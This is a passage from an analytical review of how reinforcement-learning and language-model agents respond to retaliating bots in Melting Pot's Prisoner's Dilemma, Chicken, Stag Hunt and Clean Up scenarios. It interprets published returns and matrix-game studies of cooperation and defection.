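Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. A3C is an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. Actions that lead to more reward than estimated become more likely. V-MPO also makes such actions more likely, but limits how far each update can change the policy. OPRE, a method for games with several players, switches among 16 learned behaviours and uses the other players' observations to estimate reward during training. Leibo and colleagues also trained a version of each algorithm on the players' average reward instead of the agent's own.

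Each agent trained for a billion steps, but each algorithm had only one training run per game, so small differences between algorithms mean little. The table gives the focal per-capita returns in the eight-player games, with the range across the three algorithms.

| Bots | Selfish agents | Shared-reward agents | Exploiter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: unconditional cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
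| Prisoner's Dilemma: two-strikes | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: hair-trigger | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 | 5.4 |
| Chicken: doves | 70.2–76.7 | 21.2–33.7 | 98.9 | 3.9 |
| Chicken: hair-trigger | 24.6–30.1 | 15.6–17.7 | 36.4 | 4.9 |
| Stag Hunt: stag hunters | 29.8–34.2 | 16.4–20.9 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Stag Hunt: hair-trigger | 33.0–40.4 | 24.0–27.7 | 53.8 | 4.0 |

When the selfish agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma among themselves, they earned about 7 points each, while the shared-reward agents earned 19 to 23, so the selfish agents had probably learned to defect on everyone.

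The A3C agents' returns with the grim-trigger bots are consistent with exploiting the bots for about as long as the bots allowed, then adding a few points from mutual defection. A lone defector got 4 points per encounter in the 2021 game. An agent that exploited each of seven hair-trigger bots once would get 28 points before they were all retaliating, and one that exploited each of seven two-strikes bots twice would get 56. The A3C agents earned 32.9 and 52.3 respectively. Some mixture of cooperation and defection could give the same totals, so the agents' behaviour here is only inferred from their returns.

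Comparing returns across these scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of retaliation. The A3C agents earned less with unconditional cooperators (30.9) than with either kind of grim-trigger bot, which suggests that retaliation did little to reduce their returns. But the random agent, which can't respond to its partners' actions, also earned less with the cooperators than with either kind of grim-trigger bot. The bots must therefore have differed in some other way, such as how often they started encounters.

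The shared-reward agents probably provoked the bots least, yet they earned only a fraction of what the other agents did. Retaliation can't be the main reason, because they did even worse with bots that never retaliate. Competition for green items is one possible cause. With the grim-trigger bots, the populations that had learned to defect earned three to six times as much as the cooperative ones, although Leibo and colleagues had suggested that the best strategy was probably to cooperate until near the end of the episode.

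Retaliation may have mattered more in Chicken. The selfish agents earned at least 70 points among doves but only 25 to 30 among hair-trigger bots. Part of that drop could come from the number of focal agents, which is one in the first scenario and two in the second. In Chicken, continuing to play hawk after triggering the bots would show escalation, but Leibo and colleagues didn't report whether the agents did so or backed down. In Stag Hunt, the selfish agents earned slightly more from the hair-trigger bots than from unconditional stag hunters, so retaliation had no visible effect on their returns.

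The Clean Up bots of 2021 helped more readily than the later ones. The single bot in scenario 4 cleaned if one other player was cleaning, and the two bots in scenario 5 each required two others. Selfish agents earned nothing among themselves, because nobody kept the river clean. With one conditional cleaner they earned 36 to 77 points each, and with two they earned 54 to 134. These gains may not show that the agents learned to respond to the bots, since random agents also earned 42 points in scenario 5, against 0.1 among themselves. The random agents' stray shots of the cleaning beam were apparently enough to get the bots to do some cleaning.

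Shared-reward agents did much better. The V-MPO version earned 189 points without bots, 251 with one conditional cleaner and 272 with two. These agents must have kept the bots cleaning for much of the episode, but they already cleaned when no bots were present, and the returns don't show whether they went back to the river when a bot stopped helping.

Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' own returns and how evenly the bots shared them. On average, the bots earned more with shared-reward agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken they earned much more, but inequality among them rose slightly, probably because only some of them found a cooperative agent to play with or exploit. These figures average over all of a game's scenarios that have enough bots, so they mix harmless doves with grim-trigger bots.

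### The 2022 baselines

For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues retrained the same three algorithms, renaming A3C as ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline). They ran each algorithm three times independently in every game, again with a billion steps per agent. ACB ranked first overall, V-MPO second and OPRE third, whereas V-MPO had led in 2021. The designers explain the change mainly by the addition of PopArt to ACB. PopArt rescales reward estimates so that learning stays stable when rewards vary widely in size, and V-MPO already had it in 2021. The designers warn that they didn't tune each algorithm carefully, and offer the results as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

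In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, shared-reward agents now did best. This reversed the 2021 result, in which selfish agents earned more in every Stag Hunt scenario with bots and in all but one such Prisoner's Dilemma scenario. One plausible reason is that retaliation now reduced a defector's earnings more. With 50 or more encounters in a two-player episode, an agent that always cooperates earns about twice as much from a bot that retaliates at the first defection as an agent that always defects.

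The designers didn't test this explanation, and their averages can't confirm it. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, only four of the ten scenarios averaged have bots that start by cooperating and retaliate when provoked. Shared-reward agents would also gain from cooperating with one another in the eight-player scenarios where focal agents are the majority. Even if retaliation caused the reversal, these agents' restraint would be a habit from training on shared rewards, not a response to the bots.

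Agapiou and colleagues published the results for individual scenarios as learning curves. They saved copies of the agents during training, tested each copy in every scenario, and plotted the mean return with its spread across the three runs. These curves can show whether agents earn less from a hair-trigger bot as training progresses, but not whether an agent that set off the bot then backed down, because they don't record individual choices.

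### Why the scores flatter the agents in Coins

If R is an agent's return in a scenario, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns that any tested agent earned there, the rescaled score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The random agent usually sets R_min, and the exploiter, which is trained on the scenario itself, usually sets R_max. The ACB exploiters were trained for a billion steps, as were the agents under evaluation. In several scenarios of the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, the ACB exploiters did no better than random agents, so the designers trained OPRE exploiters to replace them.

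The random agent does so badly in Coins that ordinary defection scores well by comparison. If new coins appear at the rate estimated earlier, about seven of each colour per 100 steps, a random agent that is always under punishment and loses every coin of its own colour to the bot would lose 140 points per 1,000 steps. An agent that takes only its own colour would earn 70. On a scale where the first result is 0 and the second is 1, an agent that takes every coin it can and earns between 0 and 23 points from the harsh bot would score between 0.67 and 0.78.

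The designers watched the agents play Coins and found that no baseline learned to cooperate, one of the few baseline results about behaviour and not just returns. Since the agents didn't habitually leave their partner's coins alone, the harsh bots, which punish after a single mismatched coin, must have had plenty to punish. But the designers didn't report whether an agent took fewer of the bot's coins after a punishment than before, so it's unclear whether the agents ignored the punishment or made a weak attempt to avoid it.

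A high score can also be misleading. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, A3C earned 32.9 points with the hair-trigger bots and scored 0.88, because the exploiter earned only 36.8. With unconditional cooperators, the same A3C agents earned nearly the same return but scored 0.54. An exploiter that defects often early in its training against a hair-trigger bot can get stuck in constant defection. If that happened, a score near 1 would mean only that the agent did about as well as another agent that kept setting off the bots.

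### Returns by scenario in the two-player game

Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023), in *marl-jax*, published returns for ten separate scenarios of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were presenting a software package for training groups of agents, and tested it with two algorithms: OPRE and an actor-critic method they call IMPALA. They list the game under the first version of Melting Pot and don't describe the bots. However, the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma had only six scenarios with bots, while the two-player game of 2022 has exactly ten. If the numbering is the same, these are the returns for the bots that matter here:

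| Scenario | Bot | IMPALA | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly always cooperates | 176.5 | 114.7 |
| 2 | Nearly always defects | 79.6 | 28.0 |
| 3 | Hair-trigger | 62.8 | 41.8 |
| 4 | Two-strikes | 48.6 | 38.8 |
| 5 | Tit-for-tat | 65.8 | 47.7 |
| 6 | Noisy tit-for-tat | 101.8 | 40.3 |
| 8 | Exploits until punished, then tit-for-tat | 77.8 | 32.6 |
| 9 | Exploits until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat | 78.4 | 74.6 |

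An agent that never defects should earn about the same in scenarios 1, 3, 4 and 5, because those bots all keep cooperating with it. IMPALA and OPRE both earned far less from the three retaliators than from the unconditional cooperator. An agent that always defects would earn 35% as much from a hair-trigger bot as from the cooperator, if there were 50 encounters and both players collected five items each time. IMPALA and OPRE each earned 36%, so they almost certainly set off the hair-trigger bot early in most episodes.

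The tit-for-tat result is more informative, because that bot would have resumed cooperating if the agents had cooperated. Against it, a constant defector would again earn 35% of what it gets from the cooperator, while an agent that always cooperated would earn 68%. IMPALA earned 37% and OPRE 42%, both much closer to what an agent would earn by staying in mutual defection than by restoring cooperation. Of the published reinforcement-learning returns, these come closest to showing indifference after a sanction, since the agents don't seem to have cooperated much more with a partner that punished each defection.

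The evidence is indirect, and the figures are noisy. A constant defector should earn slightly more from the two-strikes bot than from the hair-trigger one, but both algorithms earned less from it. IMPALA's return was about 50% higher against noisy tit-for-tat than against plain tit-for-tat, although the noisy bot differs only in defecting more often. Mehta and colleagues give no margins of error, and the number of encounters may have varied between scenarios. A log of the agents' choices would show whether they ever tried cooperating after the bot retaliated.

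### The 2023 contest

Two of the four games in the NeurIPS 2023 contest, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up, had retaliating bots. The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, gave the teams 22 public scenarios for development, along with the code for the bots in them. Three of the six public Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios had grim-trigger bots, so contestants could study retaliators and train against them before the test.

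For the final ranking, the organisers used 51 held-out scenarios that resembled the public ones but differed in details such as the number of bots or the mix of types. Each of the 23 teams chose up to three submissions, which played 80 episodes per scenario, and only the team's best counted. Eight teams beat the best of the 2022 baselines. The top entry used only hand-written rules, while other successful teams used reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards or preset strategies.

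An agent's written policy shows how it would respond to retaliation, even if nobody recorded it doing so. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes what five leading teams did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Team | Policy | Built-in response to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written: collects red if it sees any, otherwise green | None |
| rookie | Each player starts as a cooperator or a defector and collects only matching items | None described |
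| Tess-v1 | Trained with large bonuses for cooperating | None trained deliberately |
| monkey_king | Hand-written: cooperates at first | Switches to defection after repeated defections, with the limit set to five |
| MeltingTeam | Trained with a reward only for mutual cooperation | None trained deliberately |

Marlshmallows, the winning team, submitted an agent designed to play the same way however other players respond. It will usually provoke a grim-trigger bot in an early encounter and then continue as before. The rookie team's players also have fixed strategies, but the team prevented its defectors from starting encounters so that they would not attack their teammates.

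The agents from Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam would seldom provoke anyone, but neither team's training gave them an incentive to avoid retaliation. Tess-v1 gave its agents 30 points for an encounter in which they cooperated and took away a point for each red item they collected. It also discounted future rewards by 0.95 per step. With 65 steps between encounters, a loss in the next encounter would have had less than 4% of the weight of an immediate one. MeltingTeam changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earned 3 points and every other outcome earned nothing, which removed the incentive to defect. Agents trained this way may let bots exploit them.

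The monkey_king agent is the only one of the five with an explicit rule for responding to defection, and the rule makes it a grim-trigger player itself. It doesn't exploit cooperative bots and tolerates several defections, then defects permanently by collecting red items. This is a sensible defence once the bots have started defecting. But as described, the rule applies to everyone the agent meets afterwards, so two such agents that had both switched would defect on each other and miss the 3 points each could earn by cooperating.

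The teams drew opposite conclusions from the same public scenarios. The rookie team saw the k-strikes bots as a reason to defect, while MeltingTeam found that pure cooperation generally earned a higher average return than pure defection. MeltingTeam also tried adding bots from the public scenarios to its training, but it reported no significant benefit and slower training, partly because of implementation problems, and left them out of its final entry. This was a rare attempt to teach agents restraint by training them with the suite's own retaliating bots, but it was too limited to show whether the method works.

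To look beyond the overall ranking, the organisers used a model to estimate eight abilities for each of eight submissions. There was one ability for each game and one each for playing as a resident, playing as a visitor, defence and flexibility. The model compares each ability with what a scenario demands, converts the differences into probabilities of success, and multiplies these to predict the score. On scenarios not used to fit it, its mean squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for a prediction based only on each submission's average score.

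All eight submissions had low estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner's was the lowest, even though it rated highly as a visitor and for defence and flexibility. Its preference for red items may have kept setting off grim-trigger bots, which could explain the low estimate. But an agent that defects on everyone also does badly when most of the other players are its own copies, whether or not any bot retaliates. The ability profiles can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because none of the eight abilities concerns retaliation.

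As described earlier, one submission in Clean Up got conditional cleaners to work while its own agents ate. Two of the five teams had rules that, like that submission's, started with the agents lining up. monkey_king's agents gathered at the river during the first 30 steps, counted their teammates, and divided the roles based on the count. With two agents, one ate and the other switched between cleaning and eating. With three, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned, one switched between cleaning and eating, and the rest ate.

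The organisers present the episode as coordination within a team. The episode also shows that agents can exploit bots that help in return for help, at least when a programmer has studied those bots first. The bots apparently kept cleaning when the agents left to eat, so we can't tell how the agents would have responded if the bots had stopped. The organisers watched videos of the top 12 submissions, but the examples they published are of coordination in Clean Up and Territory. They reported nothing about what agents did after setting off a grim-trigger bot.

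### Later methods

Some later work uses Melting Pot's games without its test scenarios. *CoDreamer (2024)*, for example, reports results for agents that learn a model of their environment and communicate with one another. The agents trained and played only in the original games, so they never encountered a held-out bot.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, tested their method, MRDG, against held-out bots. MRDG stores examples of how other players behave. During play, it retrieves relevant examples and uses a second network to generate part of the agent's policy from them, so the policy can change with the partners. They trained MRDG on six Melting Pot games for 500 million frames, with four random seeds, and tested it in one scenario per game. The table gives the mean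 return and standard deviation for MRDG and three earlier methods for coping with unfamiliar players.

| Game | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 6.1 ± 0.8 | 5.6 ± 2.1 |
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26 ± 3 | 20 ± 8 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 4.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 87 ± 55 | 18 ± 31 |

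Wang and colleagues don't say which scenarios the experiment used, so the partners may or may not have been retaliators. The returns don't show which, because a return of 26 is compatible with quite different partners and behaviour. In the 2021 version of Chicken, selfish OPRE agents earned 26.2 points among grim-trigger bots, and shared-reward A3C agents earned 26.4 among harmless doves.

When the researchers removed the network that generates part of the policy, MRDG's return fell from 12.3 to 6.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 14.6 to 7.0 in Stag Hunt. They attribute the Stag Hunt loss to agents no longer being able to change course quickly after a partner defected. Changing course in this way would be the kind of response these tests are meant to detect, but the researchers infer it from the drop in returns and don't report what the agents chose before and after a defection. Removing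 the network may also have weakened the agent in ways unrelated to its partners.

The agents that Weis and colleagues trained in 2026 adapted to their partners within an episode, but in a plain repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, not in Melting Pot.

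## What language-model agents have done when the bots retaliated

A language-model agent can write down what it thinks its partner is doing before it acts. In Melting Pot, one such agent reached cooperation with forgiving bots but usually provoked unforgiving ones. Most of the other evidence comes from plain matrix games, where a model reads a record of past choices and replies with its next one.

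### An agent that guesses its partner's strategy

Cross and colleagues built Hypothetical Minds on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The agent is not trained on the game and learns the rules from its prompt. After each encounter, GPT-4 uses the agent's own items and reward to estimate what the partner was carrying. It then writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy, predicts the partner's next choice and picks a target inventory for the agent.

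Each hypothesis has a value V, which starts at 0 and changes with every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here r is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong prediction lowers V to 0.4 even from its maximum of 1, so an unexpected retaliation makes the agent reconsider at once.

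Until the agent first defects, this scoring can't distinguish a bot that retaliates after a single defection from one that always cooperates, so the agent's early play depends on GPT-4's default predictions about unfamiliar players.

The table gives average returns in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, adjusted for episode length, over five episodes per scenario. Three of the comparison agents also use a language model with the same prompts and the same program for moving around the map. ReAct reasons before acting, Reflexion also evaluates its plans afterwards, and PlanReAct writes a general plan first. PPO and OPRE are reinforcement-learning methods.

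| Scenario and bot | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Nearly always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| 2: Nearly always defects | 21.9 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| 3: Hair-trigger | 31.6 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| 4: Two-strikes | 27.8 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 28.0 | 16.5 | 38.1 |
| 5: Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
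| 6: Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| 7: Cooperates, then defects for good | 20.9 | 25.1 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| 8: Exploits until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 8.1 | 38.7 |
| 9: Exploits until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 40.6 | 15.1 | 46.7 |

These returns roughly indicate how Hypothetical Minds played. If it always defected against the unconditional cooperator and both players collected five items each time, its 78.7 points would have come from about 19 encounters. In 19 encounters with a hair-trigger or tit-for-tat bot, an agent would earn about 54 points by always cooperating and about 30 by always defecting. Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 from the tit-for-tat bot and 31.6 from the hair-trigger bot.

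The agent probably tried defecting on all three bots, kept defecting on the cooperator, and went back to cooperating when the tit-for-tat bot retaliated. This is avoidance, but it starts only after the agent has been punished, which is too late with a hair-trigger bot.

There may have been one exception, in which the agent left the hair-trigger bot unprovoked for one episode out of five. Its standard error with that bot was 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 or less for every other agent. Four episodes at 27 points and one at 50 would give the same mean and almost the same error.

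The agent also did well with the bots that exploit their partner until punished. Over 19 encounters in scenario 8, it would have earned about 11 points if it had never retaliated and 27 if it had never stopped retaliating. It earned 42.1, so it must have punished the bot and then cooperated with it. In scenario 7, where the bot permanently switches to defection without provocation, the agent earned less than any other language-model agent, possibly because it was so ready to return to cooperation.

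Cross and colleagues write that Hypothetical Minds scored highest of all the agents with both tit-for-tat bots, but OPRE scored slightly higher with the noisy one. OPRE also earned more from the hair-trigger bot, apparently by getting through more rounds of mutual defection in the same time rather than by provoking it less. By the same reasoning, OPRE's 102.5 points from the cooperator imply about 25 encounters. Defecting on a hair-trigger bot throughout 25 encounters would earn about 38 points, close to the 36.3 that OPRE earned.

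The prompt may have encouraged Hypothetical Minds to cooperate. It names the Prisoner's Dilemma and explains which colour means cooperation. It also includes instructions to work out how the agent's own play affects its partner's strategy and to keep long-term consequences in mind. The other language-model agents had the same prompts, so the prompts alone don't explain why Hypothetical Minds did so much better with the tit-for-tat bot.

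### Older models in plain matrix games

In 2023, Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 with a partner that defects once and then cooperates in every later round. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with the partner again. It also defected in every round when the researchers told it beforehand what the partner would do.

This looks like the behaviour of a grim-trigger player, which never forgives a defection, but it could also be exploitation. If a partner cooperates whatever the agent does, the agent earns more in every round by defecting. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the best choice against such a partner, especially in a game of known length. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a partner that retaliates but also forgives, such as a tit-for-tat bot.

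In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments, six of which included both grim-trigger and tit-for-tat players. The language models in those six were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models from 2023 to 2025. The payoffs were the same as in Melting Pot. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds.

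In the tournaments where each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, matches should average just under ten rounds, long enough for grim trigger to deter defection by a player that cares about its total score. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger, compared with 85% against all opponents, and averaged 21.9 points per match. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated slightly less, at 68%, but averaged 24.6 points. Random differences in match length could easily produce that gap in points, because the two averages come from only 20 and 34 matches.

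Gemini 2.5 Flash probably set off many of the grim triggers by defecting on its first move. After a round of mutual cooperation, it defected only 0.8% of the time, which would set off a grim trigger in about 7% of matches of average length. The 0.8% rate excludes the opening round because no outcome precedes it.

The two newer models responded to defection as follows in the 10% tournament. The rates cover all their opponents, not just the retaliators.

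| Outcome of the last round | GPT-4o-mini cooperates next | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Only the partner defected | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| Only the model defected | 33.3% | 20.2% |
| Both defected | 8.9% | 8.3% |

Both models rarely tried to end mutual defection. At their rate of 8.3% per round, pooled across partners, a tit-for-tat player would wait an average of 12 rounds for a model to cooperate, which is longer than the average match. The models may have cooperated sooner with tit-for-tat, because the pooled rate also includes partners that would never have cooperated in return.

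The length of the game affected the two models differently. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, future rounds are so unlikely that defecting scores higher on average than cooperating, even against grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves in these games, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7%. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation in the longer games therefore can't be explained by a calculation of how much retaliation would lower its score.

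### Models from 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It covers 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were new in early 2026 but have since been superseded. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played against 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

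The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over all opponents in the cooperation games. These games also include public goods games and a shared-resource dilemma.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
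| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The final round is informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to zero. This is good evidence that its earlier cooperation depended on its partner being able to retaliate. Defecting only in the tenth and final round is also the best strategy against a grim trigger, earning 32 points compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. The Claude models still cooperated in more than half of their final rounds, so the threat of retaliation can't be their only reason for cooperating. Affonso found that their written reasoning still referred to fairness and mutual benefit in the final round, but notes that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

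GPT-5 Nano would immediately trigger almost any bot that retaliates at the slightest provocation. Its behaviour also hardly depended on what its partner had just done, which is consistent with indifference.

These rates don't establish the difference Affonso draws between the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" and the larger Claude models as "strict reciprocators". Both groups rarely cooperate after a defection, but so would both tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players. Identifying a grudge requires separately counting how often a model cooperates with partners that defected earlier but have just cooperated.

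Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, cooperated in 22% of rounds after its partner defected and in only 14% after its partner cooperated. Affonso finds no known strategy that fits this pattern. A player that backs down when punished and then provokes its partner again would produce roughly these results, but they are averaged over many opponents, so they can't confirm that Llama played this way.

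The estimates for individual 2026 models are imprecise because the largest models played only one trial per combination of game and opponent, but the differences between generations are large. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. The results for the GPT-4 version in Hypothetical Minds therefore may not hold for later models.

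### Inferring the rule or recognising the game

A model may cooperate because it has worked out that its partner retaliates, or because it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data and remembers that cooperation is recommended. These explanations overlap, since a model that recognises the game may also know that grim-trigger players exist. Only such prior knowledge can help against a bot that retaliates at the first defection.

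*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines most closely what a model infers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from 2025, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five partners. The prompt gave the usual payoffs, a 70% chance of another round and the last ten rounds of history. It used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" but did not name the game. The researchers measured the model's choice and its guess about the partner before and after it reasoned.

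| Partner | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of cooperating before reasoning | Probability of cooperating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 73% | 17% |
| Always defects | 96% | 66% | 6% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 68% | 13% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Before reasoning, the model was about equally likely to cooperate with each of these partners, which suggests a general tendency. Reasoning made its choice depend more on the partner, but also made it much less cooperative. Cooperating less was a mistake with tit-for-tat, where cooperation was the best reply.

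In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, it increasingly mistook the tit-for-tat player for one that always defects. In one round, the model considered tit-for-tat, then fixated on the idea that its partner was trying to punish and exploit it. The partner was punishing it, but the model drew the wrong conclusion and defected.

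It identified grim trigger in only 21% of rounds. Its probability of defecting rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 93% in the last ten. The study still puts its probability of making the best choice against this partner at 88%, because defection is the best reply once the bot starts retaliating. An agent can therefore score high on this measure even if it provokes the bot early in nearly every game.

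The researchers also looked for ideas the model never wrote down, using a method that translates its internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. Words about punishment and retaliation appeared during 70% of its reasoning with tit-for-tat and 68% with grim trigger, compared with 56% to 59% with the partners that always make the same choice. In about 71% of all rounds, such words appeared internally but not in the written reasoning. However, they appeared most often, at 74%, with the random partner, which never retaliates. The model seems to have thought about punishment when its partner was hard to predict, whether or not the model had provoked that partner.

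Larger or newer models may infer more about their partners. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote Gemini 2.5 Flash after six rounds of mutual cooperation, in the tournament where each match had a 25% chance of ending after every round. The model wrote that its partner was playing either "Always Cooperate" or a strategy like tit-for-tat, and that retaliation would probably outweigh the immediate gain from defecting, so it cooperated. It clearly stated its reason for not defecting before the partner had punished it, although the partner was playing a different strategy, which repeats a successful move and changes an unsuccessful one.

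Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason instead of repeating what they have read. They point out that models exposed to much the same literature played very differently, and that uncertain match lengths made a memorised answer less useful. They also found that, in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mistakenly estimated an average match length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. This suggests that the written calculation affected the choice. The difference in playing styles is weaker evidence, because two models can learn different habits from the same literature.

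The models were also more likely to retaliate against a defection when they discussed their partner's strategy. In a coded sample of their written reasons, GPT-4o-mini and its predecessor retaliated in 76% of cases with such a discussion and 0% of cases without one. For the Gemini models, the figures were 97% and 85%. The 0% figure for the OpenAI models comes from only about 23 cases.

Disguising the game tests more directly whether a model recognises it. Affonso replaced the names of the choices with random letters, such as J and F, and described the payoffs in sentences. But the standard version still paid 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could easily recognise. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story but didn't run those tests at scale.

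*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by calling the choices blue and yellow and reducing the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 4. Open models from five families play for 100 rounds, either with the same partner or with changing ones. The lower payoff should make provocation less attractive. A player who expects a grim trigger should now cooperate if the next round is worth at least 1/3 of the current one, instead of 1/2. Changing partners should have the opposite effect, because a wronged partner may never get to retaliate. A model should change its play in both cases if it responds to these incentives, but not if it follows a remembered recommendation. However, the prompt also describes the models as humans with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which could weaken their response to the incentives.

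An earlier study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play several games under different cover stories, including Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2. Each game lasted only one round, so players could not retaliate. A decisive test would have the same model play the same grim-trigger and tit-for-tat bots twice, once with the familiar names and payoffs and once with both disguised.

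### What the map changes

In a plain matrix game, the model can read exactly what its partner did. Hypothetical Minds has to estimate this from its own items and reward, and a poor estimate can make a cooperative partner look hostile. Models can also misread a written history. Payne and Alloui-Cros found a case where GPT-4o-mini described a history as uninterrupted cooperation although its partner had just defected, but they report that such errors were very rare.

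Hypothetical Minds also had help with perception that most agents in Melting Pot don't get. A separate program turned the game image into a list of coordinates, using reference pictures that the researchers had labelled by hand. The agent still saw only five by five squares at a time, but GPT-4 also received a log of possibly outdated locations for items seen earlier.

In a text-based matrix game, an agent cooperates by stating that choice, but on a Melting Pot map it also has to collect mostly green items. The program that moves Hypothetical Minds looks for a route that avoids other items, but Cross and colleagues report that GPT-4 often chose destinations where this was impossible. The program then favoured routes with items of the intended colour, which made collecting red items by accident less likely but still possible. A model that never chooses "Defect" in a text game could therefore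 still provoke a Melting Pot bot that retaliates at the slightest defection.

Accidental defections are easier to identify in language-model agents, because GPT-4 names a target inventory before each encounter. Comparing that target with what the agent was carrying when the beam fired would show whether it meant to defect. An agent that aimed for green but arrived with red defected because of a mistake in movement, not a decision to provoke its partner.

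Some researchers ask models for an entire strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models write strategies in ordinary language, which are then turned into Python programs. The study used four models from three companies, and 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt showed a bias towards cooperation. This method lets researchers read how a strategy would respond to retaliation before it is played. But the model can't revise the strategy during play, even if losing points would have led it to choose differently.

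In a text game each choice takes one round, but in Melting Pot an agent that walks further to collect items has fewer encounters and so earns less from cooperation. Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map for items when there had been others closer to where it started. A slow agent also has less to lose from retaliation, even if it understands the bot perfectly. Provoking a hair-trigger bot at the start and then defecting loses an agent about 24 points over 19 encounters, compared with about 33 over 25.

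The slow pace also limits how much evidence researchers can collect. Cross and colleagues report that a 1,000-step episode of the rock-paper-scissors game cost about $10 and took about 45 minutes. If Prisoner's Dilemma episodes cost about the same, the 80 episodes per scenario used in the NeurIPS contest would cost about $800 for each bot.
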